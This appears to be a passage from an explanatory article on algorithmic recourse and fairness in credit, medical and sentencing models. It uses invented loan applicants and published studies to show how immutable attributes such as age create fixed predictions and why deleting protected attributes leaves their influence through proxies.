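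Writing such rules by hand takes time. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) uses software to find them in the data, as combinations of values that shouldn't occur together. The software found 2,566 rules for a census dataset in which the researchers treated age, race and sex as immutable, and they enforced a random sample of 200 to keep the computation manageable. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a lender that did the same might leave out an important rule. Some of the rules may also just reflect who happens to be in the data.

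### When one change causes another

Other links between inputs are causal. A person who earns more, for instance, will probably also save more. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that Ustun and colleagues' formulation ignores such effects, so its advice is guaranteed to work only if the recommended changes don't affect the model's other inputs.

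Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera proposed a causal version in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020). Their method searches for the cheapest intervention, meaning a set of inputs that the person changes deliberately, and calculates what would follow from it. As von Kügelgen and colleagues restate it, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ c(\theta; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_{\theta}(u)) = 1$$

with $\theta$ limited to feasible interventions. Here $\theta$ contains the new values of the inputs that the person changes, $c$ is the cost, and $h$ is the classifier. The term $x_{\theta}(u)$ stands for all of the person's inputs after the effects of the intervention have carried through. To calculate it, the developer needs a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that give each variable in terms of its direct causes and a leftover term $u$ for everything else about the person.

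Suppose that the lender also gives 1 point per $10,000 of savings, that A has $10,000 saved, and that A is still 2.5 points short. In this invented example, savings equal half of income plus $u$. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out $u$ from A's real data. Half of A's income is $20,000, so $u$ is −$10,000. Perhaps A supports a parent.
2. Make the change, for example by raising income from $40,000 to $50,000.
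3. Recalculate the inputs that depend on it, keeping $u$ the same. Savings become $25,000 − $10,000 = $15,000.

The raise adds 2 points and the extra savings add 0.5, so $10,000 more income is enough. A search that treated savings as unaffected would have recommended a raise of $12,500. Such a search can also recommend too small a raise, for example if the better-paid job is far away and A has to borrow money for a car.

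The causal version doesn't solve the problem with account history, however, so the developer still needs the linked constraint. Intervening on a variable changes its effects but not its causes. Getting older partly causes a longer account history, so an intervention that added five years of history would leave A at 25 in the resulting data.

Causal models are also much harder to get right. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that the true model is unknown in practice and that researchers have to infer it from data and further assumptions. A lender would have to estimate how much of a raise people save, and might get it wrong, whereas it needs no data to know that a person who spends five more years at an address will be five years older.

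### What medical systems do

In medicine, some researchers restrict what the search may change and others don't. Nahar, Siam and colleagues (2026), in *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease*, trained a model on 918 patients, using age, sex and nine other inputs, and published counterfactuals for two of the patients. For a patient at low risk, one of the three counterfactuals that switched the prediction to high-risk only raised the patient's age. For a patient at high risk, all three counterfactuals that switched the prediction to low-risk included a change of sex.

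Nahar and colleagues point out that patients can't act on age or sex, and recommend using these results for auditing. They also suggest that the second patient's results offer ways to lower the risk, mainly through blood pressure and glucose. The results don't support this, because each of those changes came with a change of sex, and they don't show whether the prediction would have changed without it. Deleting "aged 35" from A's letter is the same mistake. To find changes that work without a change of sex, they would have had to hold sex fixed and run the search again.

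Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues (2022), in *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations*, built a system that gives advice on preventing type 2 diabetes. They used the records of 5,582 Canadian patients, half of whom went on to develop the disease. For each high-risk patient, the system looks for the nearest point in a low-risk region while holding age and sex fixed. It also holds hypertension fixed for patients who have it, because it is a chronic disease and treating it takes longer than the period the advice covers. This restriction doesn't apply to patients without hypertension, so in theory the system could recommend that they develop it.

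Lenatti and colleagues asked seven clinicians to assess some of the targets. All seven agreed with those for a 63-year-old woman, which included reducing her body mass index from 28.7 to 25 and her systolic blood pressure from 133 to 114. But her targets also lowered her HDL, or "good" cholesterol, from 1.1 to 0.8 mmol/L, although the paper gives the optimal level for women as above 1.3. A severely obese man's targets included reducing his body mass index from 44.1 to 40. Three clinicians moderately disagreed with his targets, and the clinicians thought the weight loss was too small to help. Some also noted that patients with restricted mobility may be unable to exercise enough to reach their targets. The search had held the right inputs fixed, but the smallest change that altered the model's prediction wasn't always good medical advice. No patients in the study tried to follow the advice.

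*Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more cautious approach, used in a system that predicts the risk of death after a heart attack. The clinician has to select the inputs that the search may change, such as medication, and set limits on the dose. Everything else stays fixed, so nobody has to remember to exclude age. In one example, the model predicted a 95% chance that a 62-year-old man would die within a year. Adding 4.59 mg of bisoprolol, a beta-blocker, to his discharge medication reduced the prediction to 38%. For another patient, adding clopidogrel, a blood thinner, left the prediction at 95%.

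The predicted drop of 57 percentage points in the first patient's risk isn't a reliable estimate of the beta-blocker's effect. The model learned from a registry of Korean patients, whose doctors decided what to prescribe. Patients who were too ill for a beta-blocker may have been more likely to die anyway, in which case part of the predicted drop would reflect their illness rather than the drug. Kim and colleagues point out that randomised trials support giving beta-blockers to patients like this one, which is a good reason to prescribe them, but the trials don't confirm the size of the drop. *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (2026), which describes holding age fixed while financial inputs vary, similarly warns that when data don't come from interventions, its restrictions limit what an explanation may mention and aren't claims about what would happen if someone acted on it.

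## Who is left with no way to change the decision?

Age still counts towards the score when the lender holds it fixed, so applicant A needs a bigger raise than an older person would. Other applicants may have no feasible change that is big enough.

Applicant B is also 25, earns $30,000 and has no debt. B's score with the invented lender is 6 + 2.5 − 10 = −1.5. B has no debt to pay off, so B would need a $7,500 raise to be approved. If the lender's action set only allows raises of up to $5,000, because larger ones are unrealistic, the largest allowed raise adds 1 point and leaves B at −0.5. The refusal is then a *fixed prediction*, a decision that no feasible change by the person can alter.

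Among people with the same finances, anyone aged 40 or over scores at least 0 and gets the loan. Those in their thirties need a raise of at most $5,000, and those under 30 can't qualify. Age doesn't appear in anyone's advice, and B gets no advice at all.

Ustun and colleagues point out that the threshold also affects who can change the decision. If this lender required 1 point instead of 0, the youngest person with B's finances who could ever qualify would be 40 instead of 30.

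### When does everyone have recourse?

Ustun and colleagues prove three results about linear classifiers. The first is that everyone has recourse if people can change every input and the classifier doesn't give everybody the same answer. A refused person can change all their inputs to match those of any approved person, and the classifier must then approve them too. "Can change" here means that the refused person can reach the approved person's values, so it isn't enough that B can change their income if they can't change it to $80,000.

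The second result is that if no input has an upper or lower limit, a single actionable input is enough to give everyone a way to change the decision, even when the model also uses age. If income has no upper limit, B could always earn enough to make up for being young. But the change required can be absurd, and Ustun and colleagues give the example of an income that has to rise from $50,000 to $1 million.

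The third result is the one that matters for age. If every input has limits and at least one is immutable, the classifier may deny recourse to some people. The proof uses a simple scoring rule in which every input is 0 or 1:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j + \alpha\, x_{d+1} \ \ge\ d, \qquad \alpha < -1$$

The first $d$ inputs are actionable and the last is immutable. Suppose a lender gives one point each for having a job, a savings account and no overdue bills, takes off two points for being under 25, and requires three points. A 22-year-old who meets all three conditions has only one point. In general, someone with the immutable attribute can score at most $d + \alpha$, which is less than $d$ because $\alpha$ is negative. The result is stated with "may" because a lender that required only one point would approve the same 22-year-old.

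This can happen without any mistake by the developer. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, give an example with 150 borrowers and two inputs, whether the person has applied before and whether they are 60 or over:

| Applicant | Repaid | Didn't repay | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First application, under 60 | 25 | 10 | Approve |
| First application, 60 or over | 25 | 11 | Approve |
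| Reapplying, under 60 | 25 | 12 | Approve |
| Reapplying, 60 or over | 15 | 27 | Refuse |

The 42 people in the last row can't get younger or undo a past application, so none of them can change their refusal, including the 15 who would have repaid. Being over 60 isn't a barrier on its own, so an auditor who looked only at age could miss the problem.

### When the obstacle isn't age

Ustun and colleagues looked for fixed predictions in the data on 30,000 credit card holders, using 16 features. They trained nine logistic regression models, which are linear classifiers that estimate a probability. The models differed in how heavily the training penalised large weights. A heavy penalty pushes many weights to zero, so the model uses fewer inputs. For each model, they then ran their integer program on everyone it refused.

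The penalty had little effect on the models' error rates but a large effect on recourse. Everyone had some way to get approved under a light penalty, but fewer people did under heavier ones, because the simpler models had dropped inputs that people could change. Among those who still had recourse, the median person had to move at least one input by 39 percentiles under a heavy penalty, compared with 20 under a light one. A developer who picked the most accurate model could therefore leave some people without recourse, even though an almost equally accurate model would have given it to everyone.

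Comparing audits that held a particular input fixed with audits that let it change could identify the obstacle, which was an indicator of whether the person had *ever* defaulted on a loan. Age was also immutable but wasn't the cause, so a developer who checked only the protected attributes would have missed the problem. Replacing the indicator with one for recent defaults would have restored recourse.

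### Proving that nothing would work

A search may return no advice even when a feasible change would reverse the decision. Ustun and colleagues' integer program can prove that no such change exists, but only for linear classifiers. Kothari and colleagues developed a procedure for other models, which they call *recourse verification*.

The procedure starts by listing every combination of inputs that a person could reach, called the *reachable set*. A solver finds feasible changes one at a time, much as it does for a flipset, but continues until it has found them all. The auditor then runs the model on every entry. If the model approves any of them, the person has recourse, and if it refuses them all, the prediction is fixed. If the list is too long to complete and the model has refused every entry so far, the result is inconclusive. With raises in steps of $5,000, B's reachable set has two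 entries, incomes of $30,000 and $35,000, and the lender refuses both.

Because the list doesn't depend on the model, an auditor can reuse it for any number of models. Sometimes the auditor doesn't even need to run the model. Suppose B could reach the inputs of 10% of the good borrowers in a dataset. Any model that wrongly refuses fewer than 10% of the good borrowers must approve at least one of the people whose inputs B could reach, so B has recourse.

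Kothari and colleagues tried this on three credit datasets. HELOC contains 5,842 records on home equity credit lines, and Give Me Some Credit contains about 120,000 records. The third is German Credit. They compared logistic regression with two methods that combine many decision trees, XGBoost and random forests. These are the shares of *refused* applicants who had no recourse:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
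|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German Credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The choice of model matters, but no type is reliably better. Random forests did worst on the first two datasets and by far the best on the third. On HELOC, the random forest and XGBoost were about equally good at distinguishing good borrowers from bad, so a lender's choice between them could have reduced the share of people without recourse by nine percentage points with almost no loss of accuracy.

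These results also depend on an accurate action set, meaning the changes an applicant can actually make. When the action set for the HELOC logistic regression used only simple rules, such as allowing an input to move in just one direction, about 99% of refused applicants appeared to have recourse. The true figure was about 78%. The search overstated it by ignoring links between inputs.

In a test on the HELOC applicants refused by XGBoost, DiCE, a tool for generating counterfactual explanations, recommended impossible changes to 42.1% of them. It returned nothing for another 42.7%. About half of this second group did have recourse, but a lender that relied on DiCE would have wrongly concluded that they had no options.

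Even the correct figures are probably too low, because the action sets included only limits that apply to everybody. People have other limits too, such as the student debts that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using an audit to flag models that shut people out, not to certify that a model is safe. Their method requires inputs with a limited number of possible values, so they sorted amounts such as income into bands. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) extends the approach with algorithms that estimate how predictions respond to changes for any model and dataset.

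### Auditing groups instead of individuals

Another weakness of checking people one at a time is that an auditor can check only the people in the data. A lender might find that every refused applicant in its records has recourse, launch the model, and then turn away someone like B.

Lawless and colleagues check whole regions, meaning ranges of inputs such as "under 30 and earning at most $30,000". They call a region *responsive* if everyone in it has recourse or is already approved, and *confined* if everyone in it is refused and cannot change that. Many regions fit neither definition.

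It may seem impossible to check everybody who might ever fall within a region, but for a linear classifier it can take very little arithmetic. Consider people aged 29 or under who earn at most $30,000, with any amount of debt. After the largest feasible raise, they earn at most $35,000, which is worth 7 points. Their age is worth at most 2.9 points, and debt can only lower the score. The best score anyone in the region can reach is therefore

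$$7 + 2.9 - 0 - 10 = -0.1$$

Approval requires a score of at least 0, so the region is confined, even if the lender has never seen an applicant from it. The proof multiplies each limit by a suitable number and adds the results to get an inequality that contradicts the condition for approval. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a proof exists whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. ReVer, a method developed by Lawless and colleagues, searches for the largest region with such a proof and uses further steps to handle inputs that must be whole numbers. It took less than five seconds per region on average.

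They used it to test how reliable person-by-person checks are. For each dataset, they defined regions by fixing the inputs a person cannot change. In Give Me Some Credit, these were age, number of dependants, and any history of late payments or delinquency. Of the 715 regions, 60.1% were responsive and 18.3% were confined, meaning that no change in income or borrowing would be enough to change the decision. None of the 155 HELOC regions was confined, though only 54.2% were responsive. HELOC has no input for age, so its fixed predictions come from credit records.

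Checking only the people in the HELOC training data made 91.6% of the regions appear responsive, but this check was wrong about 37.4% of them. Two other checks tested 100 random points in each region, or only the points with the highest and lowest scores. Across the three datasets, the third of which was about detecting bots, these checks sometimes made no errors. When they did, they passed 2.8% to 37.4% of regions that contained people without recourse, and wrongly declared 0.6% to 20% of regions confined. The 20% is only four regions out of 20.

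Many of the people these checks missed may be rare or may not exist. The researchers looked for them in a separate sample of real HELOC records and found some in only 1.9% of the regions, not 37.4%. But a lender that uses a model for years will see far more people than that sample contained, so the real figure is probably between the two.

Lawless and colleagues also list the share of people with fixed predictions as 22.2% in HELOC and 7.4% in Give Me Some Credit. The second figure is doubtful. Kothari and colleagues found 15.6% for Give Me Some Credit with the same type of model. Their figure for German Credit is 7.4%, so someone may have copied it from the wrong row. The text of the later paper also gives a range of 10% to 55% for its datasets, which would rule out 7.4%.

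### Pennsylvania's sentencing instrument

An auditor who knows a model's scoring rule can look for confined regions without any data. Lawless and colleagues did this for Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which adds up points to predict whether a convicted person will reoffend. Its 37 inputs cover age, gender and criminal history, and a score below 5 means "low risk".

They held age and gender fixed but let everything about a person's criminal history change, including the current offence. Nobody can really undo a conviction, but they wanted to find out whether age and gender alone could rule out a low-risk rating. Ustun and colleagues had similarly proposed that if a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, clearing the defendant's criminal history should change the prediction. Otherwise, age alone would be enough for the model to predict that some people will reoffend.

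The instrument failed the test for two groups defined by age and gender, including men aged 21 to 25. A 22-year-old man can't be rated low-risk, however minor his offence or clean his earlier record.

It is not clear how desirable the rating is, although Lawless and colleagues describe these groups as barred from a desirable outcome. According to Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*, in the version current in November 2024, about 18% of offenders are low-risk, 78% are typical and 4% are high-risk. For both low-risk and high-risk offenders, the sentencing form recommends that the court get more information, which may help it identify candidates for alternatives to ordinary sentences. The code rejects any use of the instrument to increase punishment. A young man with a clean record therefore misses a recommendation that might have helped him, but the instrument doesn't impose a longer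 sentence.

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) leaves the risk labels off the form, in response to concerns about branding people as high-risk. But if men aged 21 to 25 can never be low-risk, a judge who knows how the scoring works could easily infer from the recommendation on such a man's form that he is high-risk.

Removing gender from the instrument wouldn't have helped these men. The proposal gave men one point and women none. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing considered dropping the point and lowering the cut-off for low risk by one, but it kept gender in. The change would have left every man's category the same and reduced the share of women rated low-risk from 30.5% to 17.3%. If the rest of the scale stayed the same, women aged 21 to 25 could no longer have been rated low-risk, because they would have needed the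 same low score as the men.

### Did the UK liver score shut out young patients?

Lawless and colleagues give another example of a fixed prediction based on age. Citing a 2023 article in the *Financial Times*, they say that a UK model for allocating donated livers prevented all young patients from getting a transplant, no matter how ill they were, which would be an extreme case if true.

The model is the Transplant Benefit Score, introduced in March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant, which allocates donated organs, says on its *National Liver Offering Scheme* page that the score is expected to give more years of life from each liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the two statistical models behind it. One predicts how long a patient will survive on the waiting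 list, and the other predicts how long they will survive after a transplant. The score reflects the difference between the two predictions over five years.

Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, tested how this affects patients of different ages. They used records from 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit, combined with synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker on standard measures than those aged 25 to 49, but their scores were very different:

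| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival after a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost all of the gap comes from the first row. The model predicts that older patients will die much sooner without a transplant, so they appear to gain more from one. A younger patient might live for decades with a new liver, but the score counts only the first five years.

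This is a large disadvantage, but a younger patient who was ill enough could still get an offer, so "no matter how ill" is wrong. Many of the younger patients would have needed extremely severe disease to reach a score at which an offer was likely, while some older patients could reach it before they were ill enough to qualify for a transplant. agediscrimination.info reported in 2023 that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60, which also means that younger patients were getting transplants.

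Younger patients have other routes to a transplant too. NHS Blood and Transplant offers livers to "super-urgent" patients first, and the score doesn't cover livers from donors who died after their circulation stopped. These donors supplied about a quarter of the 6,623 transplants since the scheme began, according to the organisation's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025).

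There is also a serious argument for the score. Attia and colleagues report that after its introduction, liver allocation shifted from younger to older patients, but mortality also evened out across ages and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. Presumably older patients had been dying at a higher rate before. But these benefits depend on accurate predictions, and Attia and colleagues warn that short follow-up and biased waiting-list data may have made the predictions inaccurate. They also found that the systems used in the United States and the Eurotransplant countries don't prioritise patients by age.

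More recent monitoring gives less clear results. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has varied between 6% and 12%. The age mix of transplant recipients has changed by more than chance would explain, but that result doesn't show which ages gained. NHS Blood and Transplant also updated the score's estimates in October 2022, so findings about the original version may not fully apply to the current one.

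"Recourse" is also an awkward term for the liver score because, unlike a lender's model, the score ranks patients against one another, so whether someone gets an offer depends on who else is waiting. A young patient would have to become sicker to move up the list, which no one would recommend at any age. The fair complaint is that the score may give age too much weight, not that young patients can do nothing about it.

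### When is a fixed prediction defensible?

Sometimes a developer should want a fixed prediction. Kothari and colleagues give the example of content moderation, where people with malicious aims shouldn't be able to get past a filter by altering a few details. An auditor can use the same procedure there but would interpret the result the opposite way, because the platform has a problem if a feasible change works.

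They argue that lending and hiring are different, partly because mistakes there don't correct themselves. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If a model permanently rejects a group, its members can't produce evidence that the model was wrong about them.

The lender's best argument for excluding these people is accuracy. In the example with 150 borrowers, also approving the 42 older reapplicants would increase the number of wrong decisions from 48 to 60. That is a real drawback, but the credit card and HELOC experiments suggest that lenders often don't face this choice, because a similarly accurate model would exclude fewer people. A lender therefore can't justify the exclusion on grounds of accuracy unless it has looked for such a model.

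How long the prediction stays fixed also matters. B faces a long wait, but can qualify in five years, at age 30, with a $5,000 raise if the lender keeps its rule. The reapplicants over 60 will never qualify, and neither will anyone blocked by a default that stays on their record for life. This permanence makes a rule that counts against older people harder to justify.

Recourse doesn't always help the applicant. Ustun and colleagues point out that if a refused applicant really is likely to default, showing them how to get approved could harm them unless the changes they make also improve their ability to repay. A lender could reasonably refuse to make approval easier in such a case.

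None of this justifies leaving B to guess. Ustun and colleagues note that a lender that lists options for every refused applicant will discover a fixed prediction the first time a list is empty. It could then tell B that no realistic raise would be enough.

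## Why does removing age, sex or race from a model not remove its influence?

Applicant B can't get the loan partly because of age, so the lender might delete age from its model. B would then get the same decision as an older person with an identical record, but few older people have such a record. Most have been borrowing for longer, for instance, so if the new model gives points for a long credit history, it will still tend to favour them. Credit history would then be a proxy for age, meaning an input that carries information about a protected attribute because the two are correlated.

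The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes omitting a sensitive attribute from making a model immune to it, meaning that results don't differ by that attribute. Deleting the attribute's column from the data doesn't guarantee immunity.

### How the weight moves to other inputs

Suppose that how well people repay depends on their credit history and their age:

$$y = \beta x + \gamma a + \varepsilon$$

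Here $y$ is repayment, $x$ is years of credit history, $a$ is age, and $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else, which is unrelated to either input. To avoid a constant term, measure each quantity as a difference from its average. Since older people tend to have longer credit histories, we can split age into two parts:

$$a = \delta x + v$$

The first part, $\delta x$, is the average age of people with that much credit history. The second part, $v$, is how much older or younger a particular person is than that average. Putting this into the first equation gives

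$$y = (\beta + \gamma\delta)\,x + \gamma v + \varepsilon$$

A model fitted without age therefore gives credit history a weight of $\beta + \gamma\delta$, where $\beta$ is credit history's own influence and $\gamma\delta$ is influence transferred from age. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The same algebra works for sex or race if $a$ is 0 for one group and 1 for the other.

The invented lender's first rule gave 0.1 points per year of age and nothing for credit history, so $\gamma$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0. If each extra year of credit history goes with two extra years of age on average, and income and debt give no further information about age, then $\delta$ is 2. The weight on credit history rises from 0 to 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so credit history now affects everybody's score.

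Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, define a proxy more strictly: it must both correlate closely with the protected attribute and influence the model's output. Credit history would not have met that definition under the first rule, because it had no influence on the output until age was removed.

Deleting the proxies as well is unrealistic. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that nearly every commonly used input is at least partly correlated with protected group membership, and that some strongly correlated inputs may still be legitimate, such as education in hiring. A lender that deleted everything related to age would also lose income and debt.

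### When removal lowers accuracy

Without age, the model has no information about $\gamma v$. Its average squared error therefore rises by $\gamma^2\,\text{Var}(v)$, where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The influence of age that survives through credit history has a variance of $\gamma^2\delta^2\,\text{Var}(x)$. Together, the two amounts make up the whole original influence of age:

$$\gamma^2\,\text{Var}(a) = \gamma^2\delta^2\,\text{Var}(x) + \gamma^2\,\text{Var}(v)$$

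In this simple case, the lender loses accuracy exactly to the extent that it removes age's influence. If the ages of people with the same credit history have a standard deviation of eight years, their scores will typically be off by about 0.8 points, which is as much as $4,000 of income changes a score.

If $\gamma$ is zero, age adds nothing to the prediction, and the lender can delete it without making the prediction less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that if race and sex also added nothing, a developer with enough data on white men could use their records alone to build a model that is accurate for everyone. Yet many people ask for both representative data and the removal of protected attributes, even though representative data matter most when those attributes are informative.

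Removal also costs nothing when $v$ is close to zero, but that is because it achieves nothing. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that this isn't limited to linear models. If the other inputs $x$ fully determine the protected attribute $z$, so that $z = g(x)$, then any model $f(x, z)$ can be rewritten as

$$\tilde{f}(x) = f(x, g(x))$$

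The new model never takes $z$ as an input, but it makes the same decision about each person as the original model. Lipton and colleagues think it should be no less legally suspect.

Other data are unlikely to reveal a protected attribute perfectly, but a company with a lot of data can get close. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) warn that months or years of online activity may reveal a person's demographic group in many ways. Deleting the Facebook fields for a gay person's sex and the sex they are interested in would almost certainly not hide that they are gay, because their friends' profiles would still reveal it. Similarly, a lender that added pension contributions and shopping habits to its model would narrow down each applicant's age. Its predictions would improve, and age would regain most of its influence.

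A less accurate score doesn't always lead to a worse decision, since an applicant who is 5 points above the threshold will get the loan either way. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) prove that no policy that ignores the protected attributes is the best available if two conditions hold. Some people must be near the threshold, and people with the same estimated risk when the protected attributes are left out must differ in estimated risk when all inputs are used. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, which may be small because the people whose decisions change are often close to the threshold, where approving and refusing are about equally good.

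### Applicants who are unusual for their age

The error for an individual is $\gamma v$, so it is largest for people whose age is furthest from what their credit history would suggest.

Suppose that its past borrowers are 40 on average and have 10 years of credit history. Under the first rule, the average borrower got 4 points for age. Credit history now gives that borrower only 2, so raising the constant from −10 to −8 would keep the average score the same. But the lender can no longer predict repayment as well, so it decides to be more cautious and sets the constant at −9:

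$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} + 0.2 \times \text{years of credit history} - 3 \times \text{debt} - 9$$

Applicant A has five years of credit history and now scores 8 + 1 − 3 − 9 = −3. A 50-year-old applicant has the same finances as A but only two years of credit history, perhaps after moving from abroad. Applicant C is a 25-year-old apprentice who earns $20,000 and has no debt and two years of credit history.

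| Applicant | Score with age | Raise needed | Score without age | Raise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.5 | $12,500 | −3.0 | $15,000 |
| 50-year-old with A's finances | 0 | None | −3.6 | $18,000 |
| C | −3.5 | $17,500 | −4.6 | $23,000 |

The 50-year-old got the loan under the old rule but doesn't under the new one. People with two years of credit history, like this applicant, are 24 on average, so the new rule scores the applicant much as the old rule would have scored a 24-year-old. This lowers the score by 2.6 points, and the lender's caution lowers it by another 1. If the old rule was right about how age relates to repayment, the new rule scores this applicant far too low.

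C's income will rise a lot when the apprenticeship ends, so suppose a raise of up to $20,000 is feasible. With age in the model, C needs a $17,500 raise and can eventually get the loan. Once the lender removes age, C needs a $23,000 raise, so the refusal becomes a fixed prediction and this young applicant has no recourse.

This shows only that such a result is possible, and it depends heavily on how cautious the lender is. With a constant of −8, C would need $18,000, which is feasible, and A would need only $10,000, less than under the first rule. A gains because people with five years of credit history are 30 on average, so the model no longer fully penalizes A for being young. An ordinary refit would tend to raise young people's scores for this reason, since some have longer histories than others their age.

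### "Be 50" in another form

Removing age also changes the advice that a search can return. A developer who has removed age no longer needs to hold it fixed, but still has to limit increases in credit history. Otherwise, because A is 3 points short and each year of credit history is worth 0.2 points, the search could return "have 20 years of credit history", which A could not achieve before age 40.

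The proxy might also be something A can change. If older borrowers earned more, removing age from the model would shift some of its weight to income. Each extra $5,000 would then gain A more points than before, partly because a higher income would make A resemble an older borrower. A might need a smaller raise, but wouldn't necessarily be any more likely to repay.

Reducing a model's reliance on age, rather than deleting age from the model, could have similar side effects. *Counterfactual Training* describes how to train a model to be less sensitive to immutable inputs. The method restricts each input separately, and the paper describes this as a simplification because, for example, older people may have completed more education.

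### The case for leaving protected attributes out

Someone can accept all this and still think a lender shouldn't use age. Under the first rule, A gets 2.5 fewer points than a 50-year-old with identical finances because of how *other* young people have repaid their loans. A has done nothing to deserve this and can't change it. A rule without age may still disadvantage young people on average, but it always gives two people with the same record the same score. It is also easy to check, and it prevents the crudest kind of discrimination, in which a lender takes points off applicants for belonging to a group.

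A good objection to the argument about accuracy is that a model can be accurate about the wrong thing. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police in the United States often arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially for minor offences such as drug use. A model that uses race to predict arrests can mistake this difference for a difference in behaviour. Its predictions of arrests would improve, but they might become a worse guide to who commits crimes. Removing race wouldn't fully solve this, because proxies would carry some of the same bias. Developers often respond by predicting arrests for violent crime instead, which researchers believe are less affected by this bias.

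Using protected attributes can also do harm outside the decision. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, who are mostly critical of excluding these attributes, worry that race-specific risk estimates in medicine could encourage false claims about inherent differences between races. Estimates that differ by sex could reduce trust in the courts. They accept that exclusion may sometimes do more good than harm, and cite research finding that the loss from exclusion is sometimes smaller than expected.

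### The case against

Critics reply that the rule guarantees very little. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that a decision-maker could satisfy it by giving everyone the same decision, and that in some situations following it makes discrimination worse. The rule also doesn't stop anyone who wants to discriminate. Until the 1960s, some American officials kept black citizens from voting with literacy tests that didn't have to mention race. Dwork and colleagues cite redlining, in which lenders refuse to serve certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or aren't white.

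Excluding a protected attribute can also hurt the group it is supposed to protect. COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to estimate the risk of reoffending, gives scores that don't depend on sex. In Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with the same score. Women with a seven were about as likely to reoffend as men with a five. A judge who applied one cut-off to everyone would therefore be stricter with women than with men who were equally likely to reoffend. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women to avoid this.

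Their medical example is even stronger, because the people being assessed want an accurate prediction. Asian Americans are more likely to have diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index. If doctors use a model without race and screen everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, they will in effect screen white patients whose true risk is at least 1%, but Asian patients only if their true risk is at least 3%. As a result, some white patients get tests they don't need, and some Asian patients who should be tested are missed.

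It is less clear that this argument helps A. More accurate predictions help women in Broward County because a model without sex overstates their risk. In the invented lender's data, age counts against young applicants, so adding it back would lower their scores on average. Older applicants would benefit, particularly those with short credit histories. Anyone who objects to exclusion on behalf of a protected group first needs to know whether it makes the model overstate or understate that group's risk.

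Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, offer a way to help a disadvantaged group even when accurate predictions count against it. They argue that a concern for fairness should change only how one uses a prediction, not how one makes it. A college could use race to predict applicants' performance as accurately as possible, then set different thresholds for different groups. In their admissions example, including race increased both equity and efficiency. The argument is convincing as long as the college adjusts the thresholds. A lender that put age back into its model but kept a single threshold would make more accurate predictions without helping B.

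Discarding demographic information also makes bias harder to detect, as *Race-Aware Algorithms* points out. To find out whether the second rule is harder on young people, a lender has to compare the rule's decisions by age, which it can't do if it has deleted everyone's date of birth. This is a reason to keep ages on file for audits, but it doesn't require the lender to use them in decisions.

### Equalising groups without using group membership

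Some developers use the protected attribute during training to make approval rates more equal, but the finished model doesn't take it as an input. Lipton and colleagues criticise these methods, which go further than deleting the attribute.

Lipton and colleagues use invented hiring data to show how sex can still influence a model that excludes it. In the data, employers had hired only on work experience, which averaged about 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair on average, but hair length had never affected hiring. Lipton and colleagues then applied an existing method for equalising hiring rates between men and women. The resulting model couldn't use sex, so it gave an advantage to people with long hair. Hiring rates became nearly equal, but the model rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience and favoured some long-haired men who had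 less.

No real employer is likely to use hair length, so the researchers repeated the test on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at almost the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. Although the other inputs only weakly indicated sex, when the researchers applied the equalising method to half of the applicants, 5 of the 43 people who lost their places were women, whose records looked more like those of male applicants. Separate thresholds for men and women avoided this and could make admission rates almost equal with less than a 1% drop in accuracy. The equalising method couldn't raise the women's rate above 77.6% of the men's.

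How much accuracy a model loses by ignoring group membership therefore depends on how equal the results have to be. In simulations, *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) found that models with and without access to group membership had similar error rates when the limit on unfairness was loose. As the limit became stricter, error rates rose sharply for the models without access, partly because they had to infer each person's group.

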